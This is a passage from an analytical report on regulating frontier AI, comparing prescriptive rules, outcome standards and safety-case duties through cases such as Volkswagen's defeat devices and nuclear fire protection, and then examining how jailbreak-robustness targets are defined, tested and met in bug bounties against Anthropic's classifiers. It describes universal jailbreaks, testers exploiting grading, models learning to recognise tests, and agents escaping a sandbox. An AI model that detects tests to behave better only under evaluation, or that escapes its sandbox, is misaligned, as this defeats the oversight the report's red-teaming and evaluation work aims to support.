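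Rules typically cost more to write, because officials have to find out what the right requirement is. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to work out what they mean, and so does everyone who judges compliance. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often people will use the requirement. Suppose officials would spend $10 million on a precise rule for AI safeguards, or $1 million on a loose standard. Assessing each launch then costs $100,000 under the rule and $1 million under the standard. (These figures are invented.)

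launches needed to repay the rule = extra cost of writing it ÷ saving per launch

= ($10 million − $1 million) ÷ ($1 million − $0.1 million) = 10

A speed limit applies to millions of journeys, so the cost of setting it is recovered almost at once. Suppose a rule for AI developers had to cover ten model launches to recover its extra cost. Five developers that each launch two models a year would take a year to reach that number. If new attacks made the rule obsolete after six months, only half of the extra cost would have been recovered.

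Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with a rule whose requirements they can easily learn than with a standard whose meaning a court will decide later. This is a serious weakness in a standard meant to prevent catastrophes, because the court might not interpret it until after an attack. Having a reviewer judge each model before release largely solves the timing problem, but someone still has to pay for a new judgment at every launch.

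Kaplow separated the question of when a requirement's content is decided from the question of how complex it is. "Never publish the weights" is a simple rule, while a court applying a one-line standard could consider dozens of factors. A company can therefore keep its requirements short without making them vague.

### When to require a result, and when to require a plan

According to Coglianese and Nash, performance-based rules work only if officials can specify, measure and monitor performance. In one of their examples, a regulator could require that vegetation beside railway tracks "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that it stay at least three feet from the track. The first rule covers the danger itself, but a railway and an inspector may disagree about whether a particular bush violates it. An inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but a dry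 bush four feet away complies and can still catch fire.

Some results also have to be predicted. A monitor in a factory chimney can measure emissions, but the operator of a nuclear plant has to estimate the chance of a meltdown with a computer model. Officials who don't trust the operator's model may prescribe how to build it, which removes much of the flexibility. Some firms, especially small ones, would also rather have instructions than pay to find their own way of complying.

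Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, described an alternative for cases where results are hard to monitor and firms differ a great deal. A regulator can intervene when a firm plans, acts, or produces output, and management-based rules apply at the planning stage. The firm must study its own hazards, write procedures to control them, and check that staff follow the procedures. A requirement to write a safety case is a rule of the same kind.

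Meat inspection shows why a regulator might want such a rule. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to plan for hazards instead. Each plant draws a flow chart of its production and identifies the critical points where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and decides how often to check it. When a reading falls outside the limit, staff have to find the cause, prevent it from recurring, and keep the affected food off the market.

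The plant doesn't need approval for its plan before it starts, but inspectors can read the records, take their own samples, and later find the plan inadequate. American regulators imposed similar duties on firms that handle dangerous chemicals after an accident at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984.

Even scholars who take planning duties seriously see limits to them. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can produce positive results, but probably not results large or reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. The government also has to stay involved. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, they describe it as a "meta-regulator" that directs firms to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately.

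These conditions make a rough checklist. The second and fifth questions owe most to the cases that follow.

| Question | A "yes" favours |
|---|---|
| Do experts understand the hazard and agree on a measure that reduces it in most settings? | A prescribed measure |
| Will someone update the measure, or withdraw it, when it proves wrong? | A prescribed measure |
| Will enough decisions use the rule before it goes out of date? | A precise rule, about measures or results |
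| Can someone define the result and measure it before serious harm occurs? | A required result |
| Will the measurement still track the harm when firms try to score well? | A required result |
| Are results hard to measure, and do firms differ in their hazards? | A required plan or argument |
| Can a reviewer recognize a bad plan and stop the firm from acting on it? | A required plan or argument |

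### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced detailed local building rules with a national performance-based code in the early 1990s. The code required roofs and exterior walls to keep out water that could cause damage, and structural parts to last at least 50 years. Builders could choose the materials and design. Local councils checked the plans and the work, but the Building Act of 1991 let owners hire private certifiers instead.

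Over the following decade builders put up tens of thousands of houses with smooth plastered walls and often little or no roof overhang. Water got in through cracks and poorly sealed joints, and it stayed there because many of the walls had no drained gap behind the cladding. A 1995 change to the national timber standard had allowed untreated pine in wall frames, and the wet pine rotted. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of around NZ$11 billion.

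The political scientist Peter May studied the failure in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003). He was concerned more with accountability for results than with the idea of a performance-based code. The code's goals were loosely worded, and the people who judged whether a design met them had no precise test. They also had too little reason to be strict, since a certifier who rejected too many plans could lose customers. Nobody could observe the required result when the decision had to be made, because a wall that would rot in six years looked the same as one that would last fifty.

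One cause was an official prescriptive standard that permitted builders to use untreated pine, so the case doesn't simply favour prescription. After the scandal, the government kept the performance-based code but licensed builders, required councils to be accredited, and brought back treated timber. Designers who wanted to follow the official solution for walls now had to score each building for risk, with points for factors such as strong winds, extra storeys and narrow eaves. A high score meant they had to leave a drained gap behind the cladding.

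### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit and let the manufacturer choose the technology. They measured compliance in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The rule met most of the conditions for a good performance standard because the target was precise, the measurement was repeatable, and the test took place before the car went on sale.

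Volkswagen wrote software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced in September 2015 that some of the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of pollution in normal driving. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

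Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them. The two Volkswagens emitted far more on the road than the limit allowed. California's regulator repeated the tests and pressed the company for an explanation. After regulators threatened not to approve its models for the next year, Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

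In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use the scandal to illustrate how companies game specific rules. That is fair if "rule" means any precise requirement, but the emission limit was also an outcome standard that left manufacturers free to choose their methods. Outcome standards checked by a narrow test are likely to invite box-ticking, just as checklists do. American law also included a useful prescriptive rule, a ban on "defeat devices" (software or equipment that weakens emission controls in normal use), so the EPA could act against the software itself as well as the excess emissions.

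In 2017 the European Union added a road emissions test for new types of car, with a limit that was at first about twice the laboratory limit. Road tests are less repeatable because traffic and weather vary, but regulators accepted this to get a measurement that was much harder to anticipate and closer to what people breathe.

### Two routes for nuclear fire protection

In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to insulating foam. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, because cables for main and backup systems ran close together. Operators kept the reactor's core covered with water by improvising.

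The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1980 with a prescriptive rule for older plants. An operator had to protect one set of the equipment that shuts the reactor down safely, generally in one of three ways:

- a barrier that withstands fire for three hours
- a barrier that withstands fire for one hour, with fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system
- 20 feet of space with nothing flammable in it, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

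Most of these plants already existed, and many couldn't meet the rule in their cramped cable rooms. The NRC granted hundreds of exemptions. Some operators planned to send staff to work valves by hand during a fire instead of installing the required barriers, sometimes without the NRC's approval. In the early 1990s, tests showed that Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that dozens of plants had installed to comply with the rule, could fail well before its rated time.

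Since 2004, operators have been able to choose a performance-based standard from the National Fire Protection Association. Operators that choose it model where fires could start, which cables they would reach, and how likely they are to damage the core. Their plants can make some changes without asking the NRC first, as long as each change raises the estimated yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in 10 million. Operators of nearly half the country's reactors chose this standard. The NRC did not approve the first plant's new program until 2010, partly because the analysis is so demanding.

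The performance-based route lets an operator spend money where fire is most dangerous rather than wherever two cables are 19 feet apart. It also has the problem Coglianese and Nash described, because the NRC has to examine the model as carefully as it would have examined the barriers. No fire has melted the core of an American commercial reactor under either set of rules, so the accident record can't show which is safer. The NRC has to judge the routes by the quality of the analysis and tests of their parts.

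### A default with a way out

Many regulators combine a required result with one officially accepted way to reach it. Australia's building code calls such a method a "deemed-to-satisfy" solution. A builder who follows it counts as meeting the performance requirement without further proof. A builder who wants to use a different method can submit evidence that it meets the requirement, or that it is at least as good as the official solution. This gives small firms instructions to follow while still allowing inventive firms to use other methods.

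The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 similarly gives British employers general duties and lets the regulator approve codes of practice that explain how to fulfil some of them. Departing from a code isn't an offence in itself. But if prosecutors prove that a firm didn't follow a relevant part of the code, the court will find it at fault unless the firm can show that it complied with the law in some other way.

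Both arrangements put the burden of proof on the firm that departs from known practice, since that firm probably knows the most about its own method. They also address a problem with lists of AI safeguards. The hypothetical company that serves forty vetted vaccine laboratories without a classifier would fail a list that requires one. Under an approved code, it could release its model if it showed that vetting and logging protected the public as well as a classifier would.

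The default has to be good, though, and someone has to be able to withdraw it. When an accepted solution is wrong, every builder who relies on it repeats the mistake in good faith, as happened with untreated timber in New Zealand. If a regulator accepted any classifier that blocks 99 percent of test prompts, the hypothetical company with the broken classifier would be deemed to comply. A drafter could prevent this by suspending the default for any model with a known universal jailbreak, so that its developer has to prove compliance in the ordinary way.

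The EU has a version of this design for AI. Schuett and colleagues explain that companies that follow the standards of officially appointed bodies get a "presumption of conformity" with the law. Because industry often has a strong influence on how standards are written, they suggest that regulators could reserve the power to decide which standards carry the presumption.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI

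Schuett and colleagues worked through questions like those in the checklist for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They considered nine safety practices from a list the British government published in 2023 and asked how specific a legal requirement for each should be. Their answers for six of them were:

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards fit which capabilities |
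| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Abstract | The best way to draw out a model's abilities differs between models |
| Prevention of misuse | Abstract, perhaps with objectives such as a level of jailbreak robustness | The most effective techniques keep changing |
| Controls on training data | Abstract | Nobody knows the full range of risks a dataset can create |
| Security | In the middle | Details vary, but national security experts already know a lot about sophisticated attackers |
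| Reports to the government | Specific | The useful categories of information are fairly clear, and companies may prefer to withhold them |

They recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and closely watch how developers apply them. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practices emerge and officials gain expertise, the requirements should become more specific.

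The scale from abstract to specific doesn't separate how precise a rule is from whether it governs results or means, and that distinction matters for if-then commitments. A required level of jailbreak robustness ranks as fairly abstract because it leaves the technique open. But a developer would find a limit on how often testers may succeed in jailbreaking a model quite precise. The entry for misuse amounts to advice to write a precise rule about results and avoid one about means.

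The theory fits frontier AI well in several respects. There are few leading developers, so regulators can examine each one's case. These companies are rich enough to cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires, so the worry that small firms need simple instructions hardly applies. Their risks also differ, since one may run a public app while another sells to vetted laboratories. And they know far more about their models than officials do. These conditions favour requiring a plan or argument from each developer, with the government as meta-regulator.

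But Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make developers spend too little on safety, and it is hard to say which form of rule that supports. Such a developer might interpret a broad principle in its own favour, or it might comply with a specific rule while defeating its purpose. Their main conclusion is that regulators need to supervise developers closely under either approach.

The recommendation depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since finding a flaw in an argument is easier than constructing the argument. But reviewers failed in the older cases. New Zealand's certifiers approved walls that rotted, and an independent adviser supported the Nimrod's safety case without checking it properly. Both reviewers depended on goodwill or fees from the people they were reviewing.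 A well-funded public body might do better, but it would need staff who could argue with a developer's best researchers about the developer's own model.

Regulators in other industries also had advantages that AI regulators lack. Schuett and colleagues point out that the US military developed nuclear technology first, so nuclear regulators initially knew more than the companies did. Analysts of fire risk at nuclear plants can draw on decades of equipment records and on experiments that burned real cables. There is no comparable evidence for estimating the chance that someone who gets help from a model goes on to carry out an attack.

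The biggest difference is probably that AI safeguards face opponents who learn. Jailbreakers look for weak points and study how others got past the same safeguard. A fire barrier that lasts an hour in a fair test this year should last about an hour next year, whereas a classifier that resists attackers for 100 hours today may resist for far less once someone publishes a new technique. A regulator can't assume that a product that passed a test once would still pass, so the cost of measuring results recurs.

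Volkswagen's engineers chose to cheat on emissions tests, but an AI model might learn during training to recognize tests and behave better in them without anyone at the company intending it. A ban on deliberate cheating therefore wouldn't be enough. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines would block a training run if a model recognized tests too often, which treats test recognition as a fault in itself, much as American law treats defeat devices.

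New Zealand had to repair its houses one at a time, but an AI company that runs its model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user in an afternoon. A regulator could therefore let a developer with fast monitoring rely on a less certain test result before release. This would not work for published or stolen weights, which nobody can recall, or if a single jailbreak gives an attacker everything they need before the developer fixes it.

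On this checklist, no single form suits the whole biological-weapons example. A short list could cover record-keeping, reports to the government, and other basics that experts already agree on. Tight, frequently repeated tests suit the measurable parts, such as how long a jailbreak takes. Nobody can measure the overall risk in advance, so assessing it has to rest on an argument. The advice on misuse that Schuett and colleagues gave in July 2024 would now need some revision by their own reasoning. Anthropic has run classifiers as part of its ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025. A regulator could therefore reasonably make classifiers a default for models that could help people with basic technical training build a biological weapon, with the burden of proof on any developer that doesn't use them.

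### Evidence that would favour each form

Accident investigations would help settle how long the list should be. If investigators repeatedly found that a company had left out a known precaution, that would be a reason to prescribe it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 provides evidence both for and against prescribing safeguards. OpenAI wasn't running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, and a rule might have prevented that omission. But it did have a sandbox, the standard precaution, and its agents got out anyway. Kaplow's analysis is also a reason to record how long each safeguard stays useful, since a measure that has protected six generations of models is a much better candidate for a rule than one that engineers replace every year.

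An outcome standard works only if test scores predict what happens after release. A regulator could take ten released models, rank them by how long expert testers needed to jailbreak them, and rank them again by how many serious jailbreaks appeared in use over the next six months. The second ranking would have to account for popularity, since models with more users attract more attackers. Close agreement between the rankings would be evidence that a required score reflects safety in use. If models with excellent scores did badly in use, the test would have the same defect as the laboratory emissions tests that Volkswagen's cars passed.

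The case for a comparative standard would be stronger if the gap between the best developers and the rest came from cheap measures that anyone could copy. If it came from differences in what the companies sell, copying the leader might achieve little.

Researchers could test argument standards before a government relies on them. They could plant several serious flaws in a realistic safety case and send it to reviewers who don't know where the flaws are. One flaw might be an attack route its writers never considered, as with the Nimrod's fuel leak, and another a test result that doesn't support the claim above it. If most reviewers found most of the flaws and agreed about whether to allow the release, that would be good evidence for letting developers argue their case. If they mostly approved whatever was well written, regulators would do better to rely on lists and tests, even crude ones,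 until they had trained better reviewers.

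## How a jailbreak-robustness target is defined and tested

When a company claims that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, its main evidence is usually that skilled people tried to jailbreak the model and failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. In one, the developer shows that the model can't do the harm. In the other, a red team measures how hard it is to reach the dangerous ability. Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, only the second is available, which is one reason companies rely on jailbreak testing. Another is that testers can safely rehearse a jailbreak, but not the building of a weapon.

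The tests mostly look for universal jailbreaks because, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model would help someone make a weapon mainly through repeated conversations over a long project. Anthropic based this on advice from biosecurity experts, who said that making such weapons takes a long time, demands a lot of knowledge and skill, and often fails. It did not design the safeguards to withhold single well-known facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also worries less about jailbreaks that make the model much less capable, since poor answers are unlikely to help an attacker.

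An attacker without a universal jailbreak could still defeat the safeguards separately for each question. If each answer took ten hours and the project needed thirty answers, the attack would take 300 hours, or less than two months of full-time work. But someone who sends hundreds of failed prompts gives the company many chances to notice, so the danger depends heavily on monitoring, which a search for universal jailbreaks doesn't test.

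### What a target has to settle

After Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in 2026, US officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, improvised a response. They had no accepted test to use. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. The phrase "robust to jailbreaks" is therefore open to many interpretations until a drafter settles several details.

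In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose that experts on the threat choose harmful requests that represent how an attacker would use the model. If there are too many routes to harm to cover them all, the experts can pick tasks that are unusually easy or close to harmless work, because an attacker who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. The choice of topics also determines which jailbreaks count. For example, Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, so a jailbreak for questions about nerve gas wouldn't have counted against them.

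The definition of a successful jailbreak is just as important. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Clymer and colleagues also measure the quality of the answers, scoring each from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that AI judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which makes safeguards look weaker than they are.

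Real attackers may work for much longer than any red team, so Google DeepMind gives its testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. The type of access attackers have can decide the result on its own. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic warned that a model might be unable to pass red-teaming if the company released the weights or let untrusted customers fine-tune it without moderation. GovAI wants a separate result for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards in an app and on a partner's platform.

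A target also needs a limit on how many harmless requests the safeguards block by mistake. Otherwise a company could pass by making its model useless, since "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", as Maple and colleagues put it. A company could also train its model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the underlying request is harmless. Even a small error rate matters at scale. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 10 million harmless conversations a day and correctly flags ten harmful ones, it interrupts 10,000 harmless conversations, and staff who review the flags see a thousand false alarms for every real one.

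A test result needs an expiry date because attackers invent new techniques and developers change their models. A commitment could require a new test every three months, and an immediate one whenever somebody posts a working jailbreak online.

### Five forms of target

The wordings below are invented, but companies and testers use measures of each kind.

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
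| Block rate | The model refuses 99% of a fixed set of disguised requests | Attackers can use disguises outside the set |
| Clean search | Experts find no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours | A weak team makes the target easier to pass |
| Effort needed | Experts need at least 300 hours on average to find one | An expert's hour isn't a standard unit |
| Detection and repair | Staff notice a jailbreak within two days and block it within a week | Staff may never notice some jailbreaks |
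| Comparison | Safeguards are as robust as last year's | Last year's may not have been good enough |

A block rate is cheap to measure and easy to repeat. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful requests to each model, first plainly and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. Their main measure is the difference:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to disguised requests

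Across the eight models tested, the average gap was about 7.6 percentage points. A small gap can be misleading, though. A model whose share of safe answers falls from 99 percent to 90 percent when requests are disguised has a gap of 9 points. One that falls from 70 to 68 has a gap of only 2, but it gives unsafe answers to almost a third of disguised requests. A drafter who used the gap would therefore also need to set a minimum share of safe answers. Averaging also understates the risk from a model with one serious weakness, since an attacker will use whichever disguise works best. The benchmark's organizers keep their attacks secret, partly so that developers can't train models to pass.

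Timm and colleagues chose a standard that is deliberately easy to meet. A model falls short if known or easily discovered jailbreaks reliably get dangerous help from it. The testers try 1,000 random combinations of widely available techniques and 500 chosen by experts, leaving out methods that adapt to the model's responses. Even if none of the 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3 percent of the more than 100 million possible combinations, or about 300,000 jailbreaks, could still work (at 95 percent confidence, if the sample is truly random). The testers say that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee security. A failure is more informative, because other developers have already described and deployed defences that would have prevented it.

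Measuring the effort a jailbreak takes gives a graded result instead of a pass or a fail. The British government's AI Security Institute measures how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, which Computer Weekly reported had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost in dollars. If they find no universal jailbreak, they report the minimum an attacker using their method would probably have to spend. Both measures need regular recalibration, because better automated tools could do a hundred hours of an expert's work in one hour.

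Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, depending on the threat. It looks for jailbreaks by reviewing stored conversations with slower, more accurate monitors, paying outsiders to report them, and having specialist firms watch forums and black markets. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly might evade all three methods. The company could test this by having a few people use an unreported jailbreak from ordinary accounts and timing its response.

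Anthropic adopted the comparison form for its own plans in version 3.0, when it promised classifiers "at least as robust as" its first ones. This rules out quietly weakening them, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether it means as robust as the first classifiers were when introduced or as robust as they are now. To use invented figures, suppose testers needed 200 hours to break the first classifiers in 2025, and testers with newer techniques could now break them in 20. A new classifier that lasts 50 hours would be more robust than the first ones are today, but less robust than they were when Anthropic introduced them. The first classifiers were also imperfect, since testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company identified fixes. And if the model behind an equally robust classifier is more capable, each answer that gets through helps an attacker more.

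### "Reliably, sustainably"

In the same version, Anthropic gives the whole industry a broader target. It expects that a developer's argument about non-novel chemical and biological weapons will need to make a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". "Reliably" and "sustainably" suit this threat because a weapons project needs many correct answers over a long period, so a jailbreak that works one time in ten, or stops working after a day, is much less useful than one that keeps working.

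Anthropic doesn't put a number on "reliably", "sustainably" or "difficult". For example, two experts might spend 60 hours finding a jailbreak that works on 60 percent of questions, which the company blocks after nine days. The jailbreak isn't universal by FAR.AI's definition, although an attacker could reword the questions that failed. Nine days is a small part of a six-month project, but it is enough time to ask several hundred questions and save the answers. Developers could disagree about whether this was a failure of the safeguards or rapid repair working as planned.

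Anthropic's recommendation covers individual users and relatively small teams, so testers know whom to imitate, but they have to guess how long such a team would keep trying. Developers may also rely on detecting violations quickly instead of restricting what the model will say, but Anthropic doesn't define "quickly".

### What 3,000 hours without a jailbreak would show

Suppose testers spend 3,000 expert-hours looking for a universal jailbreak and find none. Assume that such searches succeed at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then e^(−λT). The 95 percent upper bound on λ is the rate at which testers would have only a 5 percent chance of being this unlucky:

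e^(−3,000λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ 3,000 ≈ 0.001 per hour

The result is therefore compatible with one success per 1,000 hours of work. At that rate, a 2,000-hour campaign would have about an 86 percent chance (1 − e^(−2)) of succeeding.

| Attackers' total effort | Highest chance of success compatible with the test |
|---|---|
| 40 hours | 4% |
| 200 hours | 18% |
| 700 hours | 50% |
| 2,000 hours | 86% |

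The figures in the table are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower, but the company can't rule them out with this test alone. To show with the same confidence that a 2,000-hour campaign had at most a 5 percent chance of success, its testers would need about 117,000 hours without a success, or 58 people working full time for a year. To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier worked example, they would need about 6 million hours.

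If the testers had found one jailbreak in their 3,000 hours, the upper bound would have risen only from 0.001 to about 0.0016. Under a target of "no universal jailbreak found", the company would have failed instead of passing, although the two results are fairly similar evidence about its safeguards.

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but testers may slow down as they run out of ideas or speed up as they learn how a classifier behaves. If they speed up, 30 hours of testing by each of 100 people would be weak evidence of what one person could do in 3,000 hours.

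The bound also assumes that attackers are as skilled as the testers. Hired experts are probably better at jailbreaking than most people with a biology degree who want to cause harm, so the bound is too pessimistic for those attackers. It may be too optimistic about the best hobbyists on a public forum, who have no interest in weapons but might post what they find. Fifty strangers could also put in the 2,000 hours together by each spending a week on the problem and sharing their results.

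The third assumption is that the safeguards stay the same. If the company replaces its classifier halfway through, it has only 1,500 hours of evidence about the new one, and the upper bound doubles. Repairs after release should lower the attackers' success rate, but a newly published technique could quickly raise it.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, organizes such tests into a process:

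1. State the requirement. The developer turns a usage rule into a claim about its safeguards, naming the attackers and any assumptions. In the weapons example, it might claim that a person with basic technical training who tries for six months can't get sustained help.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop people who have access from getting harmful answers, some keep people from getting access, and some maintain the others over time. Protection against theft of the model is outside the process.
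3. Gather evidence. This can include red-teaming of single safeguards or the whole system, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks. Outsiders should either produce some of the evidence or assess what the developer produced.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may defeat safeguards that were strong enough at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute suggests showing the reasoning to outside reviewers and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

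The order is useful because a company that writes down its requirement before testing can't easily redefine it to fit a disappointing result. But the institute doesn't set a pass mark, so a developer could follow every step and still accept weak evidence. Experts probably couldn't have agreed on a pass mark at the time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) didn't even recommend a combination of safeguards, because researchers were still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

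### From red-teaming hours to a level of risk

Google DeepMind acknowledged in 2025 that red-teaming could measure how hard it was to reach a dangerous capability, but that nobody had a settled way to relate that difficulty to overall risk. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, proposed a method that follows the institute's five steps. In their example, a developer first decides how much expected harm per year it will tolerate.

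The developer's red team then tries to get answers to the harmful requests. For each tester, the developer plots the hours spent evading safeguards against the number of requests that succeed. Testers may take the requests in any order and use anything a novice could obtain, including jailbreaks sold on the black market. The developer pays them bonuses for raising its estimate of the risk, and they shouldn't own shares in the company. When a tester does something that would get an account banned, the developer leaves the account open and adds time to the tester's total. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks for new accounts.

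Next, the developer converts hours into risk with what the paper calls an uplift model:

added harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the safeguarded model − chance without any model)

An attempt means that a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Each chance is an average over how long different people would persist. To find the chance with the safeguarded model, the developer assumes that evading safeguards only delays the attacker:

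chance after (r ÷ Q + E) days with safeguards = chance after r ÷ Q days without them

Here r is the number of requests the attacker gets answered, Q is the number they could get answered per day without safeguards, and E is the number of days they spend evading safeguards to get those r answers.

In the earlier example, 100 people a year made a serious attempt, and without safeguards we would expect 0.1 attacks a year. Suppose that each person needs 200 answers. At ten a day, this takes 20 days without safeguards, and all 100 are willing to spend that long. If the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards takes another 130 days, the project takes 150 days. If only three of the 100 would persist that long, the expected number of attacks falls to 0.003 a year, which is still 30 times the tolerated risk of 0.0001. The developer can meet its limit without unbreakable safeguards, as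 long as evading them takes so long that no more than one person in 1,000 would persist.

The developer keeps testing after release because a universal jailbreak could suddenly reduce the delay to almost nothing. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this, the risk started to climb quickly but took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that repaired its safeguards or restricted access within a month would therefore have stayed below the limit. The month and the other inputs were only illustrative. If a few days of help were enough to cause the harm, a month would be far too slow, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open problem.

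The method gives a regulator something specific to question, but many of its inputs are expert guesses. In the example, the risk more than triples with the same safeguards if ten people rather than three would persist for 150 days, and nobody can reliably survey would-be terrorists to check that number. Clymer and colleagues call the method "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that an AI model affects risk only by saving time, although the AI might also help a novice do something they could never have done alone. The researchers think a developer can compensate with cautious inputs, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

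The estimate is also least certain when the safeguards perform best. If testers never get a harmful answer, the developer has no successes from which to estimate the delay and has to extrapolate from the hours they spent failing. As the calculation for 3,000 hours showed, a determined group could still get a harmful answer even if testers had searched for a long time without getting one.

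## What jailbreak-robustness tests have found

Anthropic has published test results for several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters used in its ASL-3 protections. They are named after a "constitution", a written set of rules describing which content to allow and which to block. A language model generates example conversations from these rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them.

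### The 2025 prototype

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack an early version of the safeguards described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

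The testers spent roughly 4,700 hours (the researchers' 90 percent confidence interval was about 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. When the researchers counted only fully detailed answers, the most successful tester had answered six questions across all their submissions.

This would have met a target of "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours". But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's app, so the company could hardly have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more lenient version to block chemical-weapons requests. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more conversations than the model without classifiers, and used 23.7 percent more computing power. In an automated test it blocked 95 percent of disguised requests, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. Nobody in the bounty program had attacked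 this version, though, so a reviewer would have lacked sufficient evidence that either system was both robust and usable.

Whether a company meets a target could depend on which questions the test uses. Only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, while more than thirty included an answer to the easiest. The best-scoring testers mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected terms. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to a software error that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged its answer. They didn't count the report against the classifier, although a real attacker could have used the error.

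Anthropic then opened an eight-level demonstration version to the public. HackerOne, the bug-bounty company that helped run the challenge, says in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the aim was to validate the classifiers. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, and four teams passed every level. One used a universal jailbreak, another used what HackerOne called a borderline-universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. The rules differed from those of the earlier test, so the results don't show that the classifiers had become weaker, but they do show that finding no universal jailbreak in one test is little guarantee that the next test will find none.

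### Four later designs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using eight questions for each. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it got the system to answer all eight.

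| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty program; outside experts found some | 0.036% |
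| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None | 0.050% |

Anthropic had largely solved the problem of false alarms. The production version refused 1 in 2,000 ordinary requests and needed less than 4 percent of the older classifiers' computing power.

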